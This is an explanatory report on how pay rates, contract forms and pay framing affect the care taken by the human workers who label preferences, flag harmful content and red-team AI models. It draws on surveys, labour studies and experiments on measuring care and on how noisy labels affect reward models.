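# How pay framing and contract form affect the care taken by AI feedback and red-teaming workers

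## Who is paid to judge and attack AI systems, and on what terms?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Google and Meta pay people to judge their models' answers, label harmful material, write examples of good answers and attack the models to find failures. People in the industry call this data work. Few data workers have a contract with the developer whose model they help to train. Most are employees of outsourcing firms, which sell their labour to developers, or freelancers who get tasks through online platforms. Nobody has a reliable count of them. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, gives a rough guess of tens of thousands of workers for the large models.

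Developers train and test their systems on the judgements and attacks these workers produce, so the workers' care matters. Care here means the attention and effort a worker puts into getting a judgement or an attack right, beyond the minimum that earns the payment. It mostly takes experiments to find out whether that care changes with how developers and suppliers pay for the work, describe the pay and write the contract. The evidence on who does the work and on what terms comes from one union survey, one research institute's map of suppliers, news reporting and job advertisements. These sources can establish what the terms are, but not how they affect care.

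### What the workers do

The best-known task is preference labeling, in which a worker reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better or less harmful one. The choice is relative, so the worker picks one even if both are wrong.

Many interfaces ask workers which of two answers, A or B, they prefer and by how much. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale running from one answer to the other, then reduced each rating to a binary signal recording only which answer won. A second model, called the reward model, learns from many such results to give every answer a score r. The usual method assumes that a person prefers A to B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%; if A scores two points higher, it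 is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the workers' actual choices as probable as possible. The developer then tunes the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

That calculation gives a label clicked after five seconds the same weight as one that followed five minutes of fact-checking, unless the developer finds a way to tell them apart.

Harm labels are simpler in form but often more unpleasant to produce. Workers mark text, images or video as violent, sexual, hateful and so on, and developers use the labels to train automatic filters or clean a model's training data. Other workers write model answers, which the chatbot learns to imitate directly (supervised fine-tuning). A newer task is writing grading rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer to a given prompt must contain. Developers want rubrics for work such as legal memos or financial analysis, where no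 program can test whether an answer works. Other people or another model can grade any number of answers against the same rubric, so one careless line can distort many grades.

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or behave harmfully so that the developer can find and fix the fault. A red-teamer might coax a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions, inventing facts or insulting a group of people. The developer can reuse a successful attack to test later models, or train a model on the attack paired with a safe reply.

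### From crowds to experts

Ten years ago, the typical data worker tagged pictures anonymously on a crowdwork site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Models now do much of that work. Lambert describes teams that use feedback from another AI model and no human preference data, partly because human data is so expensive to collect. He adds that nobody outside the leading developers knows how they balance the two. In mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, developers can generate preference pairs without a human judge. The work left for people consists disproportionately of the hard parts, which are writing prompts and working on tasks at the edge of what the models can do.

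Suppliers now recruit professionals. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) describes how Mercor, a San Francisco start-up, pays doctors and lawyers to train models, and cites reports that OpenAI had turned to Juilliard music students and former investment bankers. Some such workers earn hundreds of dollars an hour, according to Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025).

The word "expert" can be misleading, though. A worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company had sought out biologists but, apart from one task, gave them the same work as people without advanced degrees. The two organisations also report that Google changed its rules in late 2024 to encourage raters who lacked the expertise to judge some material to rate the parts they understood, rather than skip it as they had previously been encouraged to do.

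### The contract forms

A piece rate, the classic arrangement on platforms, is a fixed payment for each completed task. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a study for the Dutch research centre SOMO, reports that the platform pays only if the client approves the result. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP, describes a Venezuelan woman in Medellín who works for five such platforms at once, for a few cents a task. It also puts pay at Remotasks, a platform owned by the supplier Scale AI, at around one cent for tasks that can take hours. Scale AI disputes the general picture and says its hourly rates match or exceed local minimum wages.

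Some piece rates come with an hourly quota. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, found Brazilians checking posts for Meta through the supplier Appen at about $0.10 a post. They had to check 40 posts an hour and received $3.50 after successfully completing the hour, which works out to 90 seconds and just under nine cents a post. Dias writes that in many cases they received nothing.

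Platforms that recruit experts usually quote an hourly rate instead, but they often limit the time for each task. A former worker at Outlier, another Scale AI platform, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about tasks with a one-hour limit. Workers who exceeded it lost the task and the hour's pay. The Turkish news outlet Bianet reported a similar case in which the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and freelancers were not paid for assignments that ran over.

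Employees can face a softer version of the same rule. A worker at the supplier Telus described a five-minute allowance for reviewing a video, with no pay for the minutes beyond it. Such a worker earns an hourly wage on tasks finished within the limit and, in effect, a piece rate on longer ones. At $14 an hour, a wage that other Telus workers reported, a ten-minute review would earn about $1.17, or $7 an hour.

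Outsourcing firms hire people as employees, sometimes for years. Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, interviewed a woman who had worked for the firm Sama in Nairobi for over a decade, most recently on night shifts training AI for Meta. In the United States, Telus and GlobalLogic employ many of the people who rate Google's products. Such jobs are not always full-time. In the union survey, 45% of respondents were part-time employees and 36% were full-time.

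Working directly for the developer is less common. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes one journalist who labels AI-generated video for Meta and another who spent six months correcting the output of Grok, xAI's chatbot, until the company did not renew the contract. Both said the work paid better than journalism. Two others, one working by the task for the supplier Invisible Technologies and one by the hour for a German start-up, said theirs paid worse.

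Finally, some workers are paid only if they succeed. A bounty pays only for a successful finding, and a prize pays only the best entries. Ordinary freelance work can have the same condition without being called a bounty or a prize. The former Outlier worker had also done what the platform called adversarial probing, in two-hour slots. Anyone who had not got the AI "to break" by the end of the slot earned nothing.

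Pay varies enormously, both between these forms and within them.

| Work and terms | Date | Pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling by the task, Colombia | October 2025 | 5 to 25 US cents a task | Dawn |
| Employee of an outsourcing firm, Nairobi | April 2026 | about $230 a month before tax | Arends |
| Part-time employee, US | April–July 2025 | $14.60 an hour (median) | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
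| Independent contractor, US | April–July 2025 | $20.50 an hour (median) | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Full-time employee, US | April–July 2025 | $21.00 an hour (median) | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Expert freelancer at Outlier | October 2025 | $30 to $50 an hour (advertised) | Dawn |

The American medians come from 160 people whom the union and TechEquity reached through social media and worker networks. This is a sensible way to reach workers who are hard to find, but the sample is probably not representative, because people with a grievance have more reason to answer.

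Red-teaming is advertised at far higher rates. *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board AITraining.jobs compiles from suppliers' public listings, gives a median of $90 an hour on 4 December 2026 for red-teaming and safety roles open to US residents. The median was $50 at Mercor and $150 at its rival AfterQuery. These rates apply to people who pass the screening, with no guarantee of how many hours of work there will be or how many of those hours will count as paid.

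### Who sets the terms

Silva found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 suppliers of data work, and that Amazon alone appears to use 18. She sorts the suppliers into outsourcing firms, such as Sama, Telus and Appen, and platforms, such as Mercor, Scale AI and Clickworker. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) makes much the same distinction. The distinction is useful, but it does not determine what contract a given worker has. Silva lists Appen as an outsourcing firm, yet the Brazilians who checked posts through it were paid a piece rate.

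Contractors can also get workers through other firms. GlobalLogic employs some of its raters directly and gets others through at least seven staffing firms, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, so people working on the same Google projects can have different holiday and sick-pay terms.

The supplier formally decides its workers' pay and contracts, but in practice the developer decides much of this because it sets the budget and timetable and agrees the instructions. Silva cites suppliers that get between 14% and 48% of their revenue from a single client. Google accounted for roughly 30% of Appen's revenue when it ended their contract in 2024, a year after US workers on the project had won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google gave efficiency as its reason, and the timing alone doesn't prove that the rise played a part, but other suppliers would have noticed it. The pressure can also be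 explicit. A worker at Digitive, one of GlobalLogic's subcontractors, recalled the man in charge of rating projects for Google telling staff to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the company had not yet secured the project.

The client was even more directly involved at Sama, where Arends's interviewee worked in Meta's own software and Meta's system tracked her productivity and bathroom breaks. When Meta ended its contract in April 2026, Sama made more than 1,000 people redundant. Dias found that workers elsewhere often don't know who the client is. This limits what anyone can tell them about the purpose of the work.

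The form of payment can also change between the developer and the worker. Lambert describes a typical order for preference data as weekly batches over about six weeks, with a smaller contract priced at around $500,000. The developer is buying finished data, but the supplier may well pay its workers by the hour, and then it carries the risk that they take longer than planned. If a supplier sells comparisons at $10 each and pays $20 an hour, a comparison that takes 15 minutes costs it $5 in wages, while one that takes 30 minutes costs $10, leaving no margin. Such a supplier has a strong reason to introduce timers, even if the developer would happily have paid for slower and better labels.

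The reverse might also happen, with a developer paying the supplier by the hour while the supplier pays workers per item. The supplier then loses no money when work is slow, but the workers have a strong incentive to rush. Developers and suppliers keep most of these contracts confidential, so outsiders can't tell how common either mismatch is. Describing work as "paid by the hour" is therefore incomplete unless it's clear whether this means the developer's payment to the supplier or the supplier's payment to the workers.

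### Pay level, contract form and pay framing

People tend to conflate three things when they discuss how data workers are paid. The pay level is the amount. The contract form covers whether workers are paid by the task, the hour, the month or the successful attack, whether they are employees or freelancers, and whether the work lasts an afternoon or a year. Pay framing is how the payer describes a payment without changing its amount.

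Workers can earn similar hourly wages on different terms. In the union survey, the median hourly wage was $21.00 for full-time employees and $20.50 for independent contractors. But US law gives independent contractors no right to a minimum wage or overtime pay, and 56% of them had gone unpaid for training time, compared with 10% of the full-time employees.

Framing is the hardest of the three to isolate outside a laboratory, as a dispute at Mercor shows. *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reports that on 11 November 2025 Mercor told contractors on a project called Musen that the project was ending. It then offered them places on a similar project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21. According to Futurism's *Short Changed*, the offer email attributed the difference to "steadier task volumes" and "higher hour caps". A contractor would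 need about 31% more hours on Nova to earn the same weekly sum. Those extra hours would be a real change in the contract, but without them the email only described a pay cut in pleasant terms.

A pure test of framing would change only how the pay is described. One group of labellers might be told that the job pays $14 an hour, plus a $2 bonus for passing an accuracy check. Another might be told that it pays $16, minus a $2 penalty for failing the same check. In both groups, workers who pass get $16 and those who fail get $14.

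## How can care be measured when there is often no right answer?

Comparing pay schemes requires a number that rises when workers take more care. Nobody can observe a worker's attention directly, so suppliers and researchers look for signs of it in the labels and in records of the working session.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a worker as judging a share η of the items carefully and deciding the rest by coin flip. A worker with η = 0.8 judges four items in five carefully. Care then becomes a quantity that an observer can try to estimate. The model's weakness is that a hurried worker may well follow a rule instead of answering at random, such as always clicking the longer answer. Some measures that detect random answering miss such a worker completely.

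### Why careful workers disagree

Preference labels often have no true answer to check against, which *CleanRM* (2026) and similar work on noisy labels treat as a central difficulty. *CleanRM* gives the example of people who value emotional support and so prefer a reply that others would reject. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), notes that a cautious answer may suit a safety-critical question but irritate people in casual conversation.

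Honest disagreement can look almost exactly like carelessness. If 60% of careful people would prefer answer A to answer B, two careful workers agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, while two workers who choose at random agree 50% of the time. The developer can therefore learn almost nothing about care from agreement on that pair. If 95% of careful people prefer A, two careful workers agree about 90% of the time, so random choices are much easier to detect.

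In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 American crowd workers coded texts from published research. They disagreed more on ambiguous texts, as careful people would, but they also consistently agreed less with other human coders than those coders agreed with each other. Ambiguity alone doesn't explain that gap, but carelessness or a lack of training might.

### Known answers and the rare harmful item

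The usual remedy is to mix in test questions with known answers. Accuracy on them is easy to compute and tie to a bonus. But items with undisputed answers tend to be easy. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) took its four test questions from examples on which earlier coders had agreed very strongly. That is a sensible way to check that workers understand the task, but someone could pass all four and still take little care on the hard items.

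Harder test questions make it difficult to tell carelessness from honest error. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people working without AI tools matched the reference labels on 81% of objective comparisons and 76% of subjective ones, so a worker who misses one such item in five may still be working carefully.

Overall accuracy is especially misleading when harm is rare. If 20 of 1,000 items are harmful, a worker who marks everything safe is 98% accurate but misses all 20. A second worker reads everything, catches 16 of the harmful items and wrongly flags 30 safe ones. With 34 errors, the second worker has a lower accuracy of 96.6%, even though only this worker did the job.

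Auditing a random sample doesn't help much when harmful items are rare. If about 2% of items are harmful, a random audit of 50 contains one on average, and about 35% of such audits contain none. Planting known harmful items and reporting the share each worker catches works better. The report also needs the share of safe items each worker wrongly flags, because a worker who marks everything harmful catches every planted item. Planting too many may make workers watch for harm more closely than they would in ordinary work.

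### Agreement with other workers, and with oneself

Where no answer is known, developers can compare workers with each other. Raw agreement is inflated by chance, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa for two workers:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two raters.

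Suppose two workers each flag 20 of the 1,000 items as harmful, and 10 of those are the same items. They agree on 980 items, so p_o = 0.98. The agreement expected by chance is p_e = 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608. Kappa is therefore 0.0192 / 0.0392, or about 0.49, much lower than the raw agreement of 98%. If one of the two had marked everything safe, p_o and p_e would both be 0.98 and kappa would be zero.

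Kappa corrects for agreement by chance but not for agreement that comes from a shared shortcut. Two workers who always choose the longer answer agree perfectly, and two who copy the same chatbot come close. On 300 preference items in *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed with each other almost 80% of the time, while language models agreed with each other over 90% of the time. A developer who rewards agreement could therefore end up paying workers to copy a chatbot.

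An expert can check the labels instead, but this can take a lot of work. Liu and colleagues calculated that, on three of four preference datasets, an expert would have to inspect between 100 and 500 items per worker to tell a careful worker from a less careful one, because most comparisons were close calls. For someone who labels 1,000 items a week, that is 10% to 50% of a week's labels, and the developer might do just as well to pay the expert to label the items directly.

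Their alternative is to show the same worker some items twice. Careless labels match half the time. Careful ones match with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ allows for people who honestly change their minds. The expected rate of matching is then

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

If δ is 0.1 and a worker gives the same label on 86 of 100 repeated items, the estimate of η is (2 × 0.86 − 1) / 0.9 = 0.8. With only 100 repeats, the margin of error is about ±0.15, so a single week's result is weak grounds for a penalty. The method doesn't require anyone to share the worker's tastes. But it fails when a worker follows a fixed rule, such as always picking the longer answer, or remembers the item from last time, because the labels will then be perfectly consistent whether or not the worker took care.

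### Timers, attention checks and written reasons

Time per item is the easiest measure to collect, and a label submitted before anyone could have read the text is plainly careless. Longer times are much harder to interpret. In the union survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than half of the workers with an estimated time per task felt that it was often too short for accurate work, so a fast label may reflect the client's timer rather than a lack of care.

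A slow label isn't proof of care either. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recorded keystrokes, copying and pasting during an online survey. The people they suspected of using a language model took a median of 607 seconds, against 372 for everyone else. The difference was not statistically significant, but it doesn't support the idea that such workers are quick.

Attention checks are questions that anyone who is reading can answer, such as an instruction to tick "disagree". Language models pass the standard ones. In Xu and Malkin's study, however, only 67% of the participants suspected of using a model passed a multiple-choice comprehension question, against 91% of the others. The chatbots the two researchers tried all answered it correctly. They guess that the suspected users let a model do the writing and clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves. Checks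 can therefore still catch some suspected users, but a failure doesn't show its cause. An article from the Association for Psychological Science, *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, reports criticism of a study that took failed checks as proof of bots.

Near-duplicate submissions can reveal a copied answer, or a red-teamer who repeatedly submits one attack with a few words changed. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected model-written answers had an average similarity of 0.54, against 0.35 for the rest, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. Similarity can indicate carelessness only if the task allows varied answers. When asked the shape of a red ball, for example, most respondents not suspected of using a model wrote "round" or "circle".

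Finally, a developer can ask workers to explain their choice. A good explanation used to be hard to produce without reading the material. Now a chatbot can write one, and it may look better than one the worker wrote, so a grader who rewards polish will reward some of the least careful workers. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports that people who apparently outsourced their answers outperformed honest participants by up to 1.5 standard deviations, while giving less consistent answers on questionnaire scales.

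### Workers who hand the task to a language model

Using a model without permission counts as carelessness here even if the result is good, because the developer is paying for the worker's own judgement. Using one with the developer's permission does not. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, human curation with a language model's help matched 87% of the objective reference labels, six percentage points more than people alone.

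The first widely cited estimate of language model use among crowd workers dates from June 2023. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier on ChatGPT summaries and on human summaries written before ChatGPT existed, then applied it to the workers' 46 summaries. It classified 21 as written by a language model, or 15 on a much stricter threshold. It also classified all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything as human. A follow-up, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, found somewhat similar rates on Prolific, a platform that caters to researchers.

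Newer estimates range from almost nobody to almost everybody.

| Data collected | Group | Share flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 44 workers, Mechanical Turk | 33–46% | Veselovsky and colleagues |
| July 2023 | 168 workers, Prolific | 33–35% | Veselovsky and colleagues |
| May–July 2025 | 928 participants, Prolific | about 9% | *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research* |
| July–August 2025 | 50 participants, Prolific | 8% | Xu and Malkin |
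| July–August 2025 | 49 participants, Mechanical Turk | 84% | Xu and Malkin |

The lower Prolific figures for 2025 don't show that workers have become more honest, because the 2023 task was a tedious summary that a chatbot does well, while Xu and Malkin's was a five-minute opinion survey. The gap between Prolific and Mechanical Turk is more convincing, since Xu and Malkin ran the same survey with the same entry requirements on both. But 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may not have been separate people.

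Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a more reassuring preprint. A detection tool flagged suspected chatbot use in under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and in around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study and supplied the tool, which outsiders cannot inspect. The researchers had validated it on surveys that chatbots completed in full, so it may have missed people who pasted in only an occasional chatbot answer.

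Detectors can also harm honest workers when cheating is rare. Prolific (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 0.6% for its earlier authenticity checks. If ten workers in a thousand cheat and the check catches all ten, it also flags about six honest workers. If a supplier withheld pay from everyone flagged, more than a third of those unpaid would be honest.

Researchers who run these studies often rely on their own judgment to spot answers written by a model. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from crowds. Forty-four had seen answers they believed a model had written. They most often cited an AI-like style and unusual speed as signs, but the timing results above suggest that speed is a poor guide.

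Asking people not to use a model helps a little. In the 2023 follow-up, a direct request combined with showing the text as an image cut estimated model use from 28% to 16%. But among the summaries that still looked human, the direct request reduced the amount of key content. Some workers were careless even without a chatbot. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of participants gave junk answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

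None of this research covers AI feedback workers. The closest thing to direct evidence comes from a Mercor spokeswoman, who said the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate AI outputs but did not say how many. Futurism relays her remark from the *Wall Street Journal*.

Workers who copy a language model's answers are harder to catch in preference labelling than in surveys, since a preference label is a click and contains no prose to analyse. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose a way to detect them. The developer has a language model label the items too, then groups the items by the model's answer. Within a group, a worker gains points for agreeing with a colleague on the same item and loses points when their answers match on two different items. People who copy the model give the same answer throughout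 the group, so their gains and losses cancel out. Careful workers score higher because they agree on the items where people see something the model missed.

The method worked in simulations with two sets of subjective labels, as long as the developer's model resembled the one the cheating workers used. It protects much less well against a worker who forms an honest opinion and then blends it with the chatbot's.

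### What careless labels do to the trained model

Developers can discard careless work if they detect it, but doing so costs money. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers threw out the labels of 23 of 41 crowd workers but still had to pay them, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Undetected careless labels go into training, and the damage depends heavily on whether the errors are random.

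Suppose 80% of careful people prefer the better of two answers. If workers judge half the items carefully and flip a coin for the rest, they choose the better answer 65% of the time (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5). The majority is smaller, but a reward model trained on enough pairs can still learn the right order.

Experiments broadly support this. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports reward models' accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether they score the better answer higher. Accuracy was 84.3% with clean labels, 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random and 75.7% with half random. It fell to 53.2%, close to chance, only when every label was random. As the random share rose from a quarter to a half, accuracy fell least on safety comparisons, from 88.5% to 87.8%, and more on difficult chat and reasoning questions.

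That is reassuring about random carelessness, but only up to a point, because a reward model's ranking of prepared answers is not the behaviour of the finished chatbot. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that the next stage of training amplifies a reward model's mistakes, because the chatbot learns to produce whatever the model scores too highly. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) examined the effect at that stage using HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Chatbots did better when the reward model had learned only from the more robust preferences.

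Training on answers that a program can check seems to be more sensitive to labeling errors. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that performance fell measurably when 20–30% of the answer labels were wrong, and found no level below which errors were harmless. Because these labels are answer keys rather than preferences, the result applies more to experts who write solutions than to people who compare replies.

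*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* also estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy. It finds that the noise is concentrated on ambiguous prompts, where careful people disagree, so 39% is not the rate of careless labeling.

Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones. Suppose the workers who judge half the items carefully pick the longer answer on the rest. When the shorter answer is better, they choose it only 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the time. The reward model then learns to rank the longer answer higher, and more labels of the same kind only increase its confidence in that ranking. In this example, this happens once workers are careless on more than 37.5% of items. Lambert warns that biases towards length, formatting, flattery or a strong opening easily pass from the labels into the model.

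Most noise experiments don't test what happens when workers take a shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which is to reverse a fixed share of labels chosen at random. *Beyond Binary Preferences* tested what it calls systematic noise, a shift in how workers used the rating scale, and accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%. That noise did not include a preference for the wrong feature of an answer. The reassuring results therefore apply to workers who click at random, and probably not to workers who have found a shortcut. A pay experiment can test for the length shortcut by planting pairs in which the shorter answer is clearly better and counting how many each group gets wrong.

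## Is work paid by the task less careful than work paid by the hour?

A labeller on a piece rate loses money by thinking for longer. At 50 cents an item, someone who spends a minute on each earns $30 an hour, while someone who spends two minutes earns $15. An hourly wage removes that penalty, so hourly workers ought to take more care. In the most relevant experiment, online workers paid by the hour were modestly more careful, but each item cost about 40% more. In other studies, piece rates did no visible harm to quality, and in one experiment the workers on a piece rate made fewer mistakes. The effect of piece rates on care seems to depend a lot on whether workers expect anyone to check their work.

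### Why a piece rate should reduce care

The standard explanation comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which considers jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In labelling, a supplier can easily count items but often can't see how carefully workers judged them.

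A small version of the model shows the mechanism. Suppose a labeller chooses how much effort to put into speed, a, and into care, b, each measured beyond the minimum that keeps the job. The piece rate pays β for each unit of speed. Nobody pays for care, but the labeller values it anyway, at m per unit, perhaps out of pride or concern about the result. The effort has a cost:

½(a² + b²) + kab

The squared terms make each extra unit of effort more tiring than the last. The term kab makes speed and care compete: if k is above zero, going faster makes it harder to be careful. The labeller chooses a and b to maximise the rewards minus the cost:

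βa + mb − ½(a² + b²) − kab

At the best choice, one more unit of speed brings in exactly as much as it costs, and so does one more unit of care. This gives two equations, β = a + kb and m = b + ka. Solving them for care gives

b = (m − kβ) / (1 − k²)

With m = 0.6 and k = 0.5, raising the piece rate from 0.4 to 1 reduces care from 0.53 to 0.13 and increases effort on speed from 0.13 to 0.93. The labeller values good work as much as before, but hurrying now pays more.

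An hourly wage sets the piece rate, β, to zero. The formula does not apply when β is below 0.3, because it would give negative effort on speed. In that range the labeller makes no effort to hurry, and care equals m, or 0.6. In this example, a weak piece rate therefore reduces care only slightly, from 0.6 to 0.53, but a strong one removes most of it.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, workers enjoy working up to a point and don't mind how they divide their attention. On a fixed wage, they follow the employer's instructions about what to concentrate on. If the employer rewards the measurable part of the job, even slightly, workers give that part all their attention. When the job is worthless without the part that nobody can measure, the best contract is therefore a fixed wage with no incentive pay.

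They use this to explain why piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing, and why firms that use them often monitor quality closely. Helper, Kleiner and Wang, in *Analyzing Compensation Methods in Manufacturing*, similarly argue that piece rates have declined in recent decades because firms make a greater variety of products to more demanding standards.

The prediction depends on k being positive. If speed and care help each other, k is negative and a higher piece rate increases care. A labeller who has learned a long harm policy thoroughly, for example, may be both quicker and more accurate than one who keeps guessing. So k might well be negative for learning the rules, but it is almost certainly positive for reading each item. The model also assumes that nobody ever catches careless work and that m is fixed, although payment may weaken a person's wish to do the job well.

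### Piece rates where someone checks the work

The best-known switch to piece rates happened at the Safelite Glass Corporation, whose employees fit car windscreens. In a study published in 2000, the economist Lazear found that output per worker rose by 44% when the firm replaced hourly wages with piece rates. Profits rose too. But according to the website Living Economics, Safelite also used a computer system to trace each job to the fitter who had done it, and fitters had to correct shoddy work at their own expense.

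In the model, such a charge adds to m because care saves the worker money. If the charge adds 0.4, care at the high piece rate of 1 rises from 0.13 to 0.67, slightly above its level under the hourly wage. Safelite is therefore good evidence about a piece rate combined with a reliable quality check. A labelling supplier would struggle to copy the whole scheme, because a careless preference label usually looks like an honest difference of opinion, while a badly fitted windscreen is easy to spot.

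Studies of tree planting have given mixed results on whether piece rates lower quality. In an experiment in British Columbia, nine planters who worked under both schemes planted 20% more when they were paid by the tree. *Carrots that Look Like Sticks* (Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues, 2012) lists this experiment and the Safelite study among those in which measured quality was about the same under either scheme. It also cites field studies in which quality was lower under piece rates, including earlier research on tree planting.

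They suggest a reason why researchers may rarely see the damage to quality. Studying quality requires accurate data on it, and if researchers can get that data, the employer usually can too, and can remove the problem by punishing bad work. The damage should therefore be worst where quality is hard to measure, which is also where researchers struggle to document it. Preference labels are harder to check than windscreens or trees, so the lack of a quality loss in the older studies is weak reassurance about labels.

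Al-Ubaydli and colleagues' own experiment, however, contradicted the standard prediction that paying by the piece makes work less careful, even though the workers couldn't tell how well anyone would measure quality. The researchers hired 66 temporary workers for two days to pack fundraising letters. One group earned $9 an hour. The other earned $8 an hour plus 20 cents an envelope, or about $10.60 an hour in total. Staff then checked the envelopes for mistakes without knowing which group had packed them.

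Workers paid by the piece and workers paid by the hour both packed 13 or 14 envelopes an hour, but the piece-rate group made fewer mistakes. The difference was clearest in a tedious side task, looking up each address in a long list. The piece-rate group made 0.20 errors per envelope on this task, and the hourly group made 0.49. This is surprising because skipping the list was the easiest way to pack more envelopes. The piece-rate group also made fewer critical errors, such as sending one household a letter addressed to another, with 0.003 per envelope against 0.034 in the hourly group.

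The researchers propose that workers draw conclusions from the pay scheme. An employer who bothers to count each person's envelopes probably checks them too, so a sensible worker is careful. The researchers tested this in a laboratory game in which either the manager or a computer chose the scheme, because workers can't infer anything about the manager from a computer's choice. They also ran a second field experiment to see whether workers were careful just to reciprocate higher pay. They conclude that workers' belief about checking explains the result.

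That seems plausible for a two-day job, especially as the workers had heard that they would be invited back for the second day only if their work on the first was satisfactory. Labellers who stay on a project for weeks will find out how much the supplier checks. If it checks little, the belief should wear off, leaving only the incentive to hurry. The piece rate was also weak, since it made up only about a quarter of the group's pay. Even in the standard model, a weak piece rate does little harm.

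### Paying online workers by the task, the minute or the item found

Raising the piece rate for work doesn't seem to improve its quality. Mason and Watts (2009) offered online workers different fixed payments per task and let them do as many tasks as they liked. According to *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, by Mao, Kamar and colleagues, higher payments led workers to complete more tasks but not to do them better. This makes sense if workers are paid only for finishing. A developer that only doubles its payment per label may get its labels sooner, but it has little reason to expect better ones.

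Mao and colleagues then compared forms of payment at similar hourly earnings, with no pay tied to accuracy. Their task came from Planet Hunters, a project in which volunteers look for planets around distant stars. When a planet passes in front of its star, a graph of the star's brightness shows a small dip. Workers on Mechanical Turk drew boxes around possible dips in these graphs. Of the 1,000 graphs, 250 contained artificial dips that the researchers knew about.

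The researchers needed two attempts to match hourly earnings across the pay schemes. In a pilot, they set rates so that people working at the volunteers' pace would earn $4.80 an hour under every scheme. But paid workers were much faster, so those paid by the graph made about $8 an hour and those paid for each dip they marked made about $11. A developer who prices a task by timing conscientious people can likewise expect to pay more per hour than intended.

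For the main experiment, the researchers cut the rates and randomly assigned 356 new workers to the three schemes. In the table, precision is the share of marks that fell on a real dip, and recall is the share of real dips that workers found.

| Payment | Hourly earnings | Time per graph | Marks per graph | Precision | Recall | Time idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.31 cents per graph | $5.58 | 21 seconds | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% | 9.7% |
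| 8 cents per minute | $4.80 | 35 seconds | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 14.9% |
| 1.97 cents per dip marked | $4.80 | 28 seconds | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% | 10.1% |

Workers paid by the minute spent 62% longer on each graph than workers paid by the graph. Some of the extra time was idle, but even excluding idle time, they spent roughly 29 seconds looking at each graph, compared with 19. They found about 50% of the real dips, compared with 45%, and a larger share of their marks were right. They also earned less per hour, so better pay can't explain the extra care.

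The more careful work, paid by the minute, cost about 4.6 cents a graph, compared with 3.3 cents for work paid by the graph. For the price of five graphs at the minute rate, the researchers could have bought seven at the task rate and used the extra two for second opinions. Second opinions would help if hurried workers miss dips at random, but much less if they all miss the same faint ones. There are signs that they do, since workers paid by the graph had the worst recall of any group on the hardest graphs.

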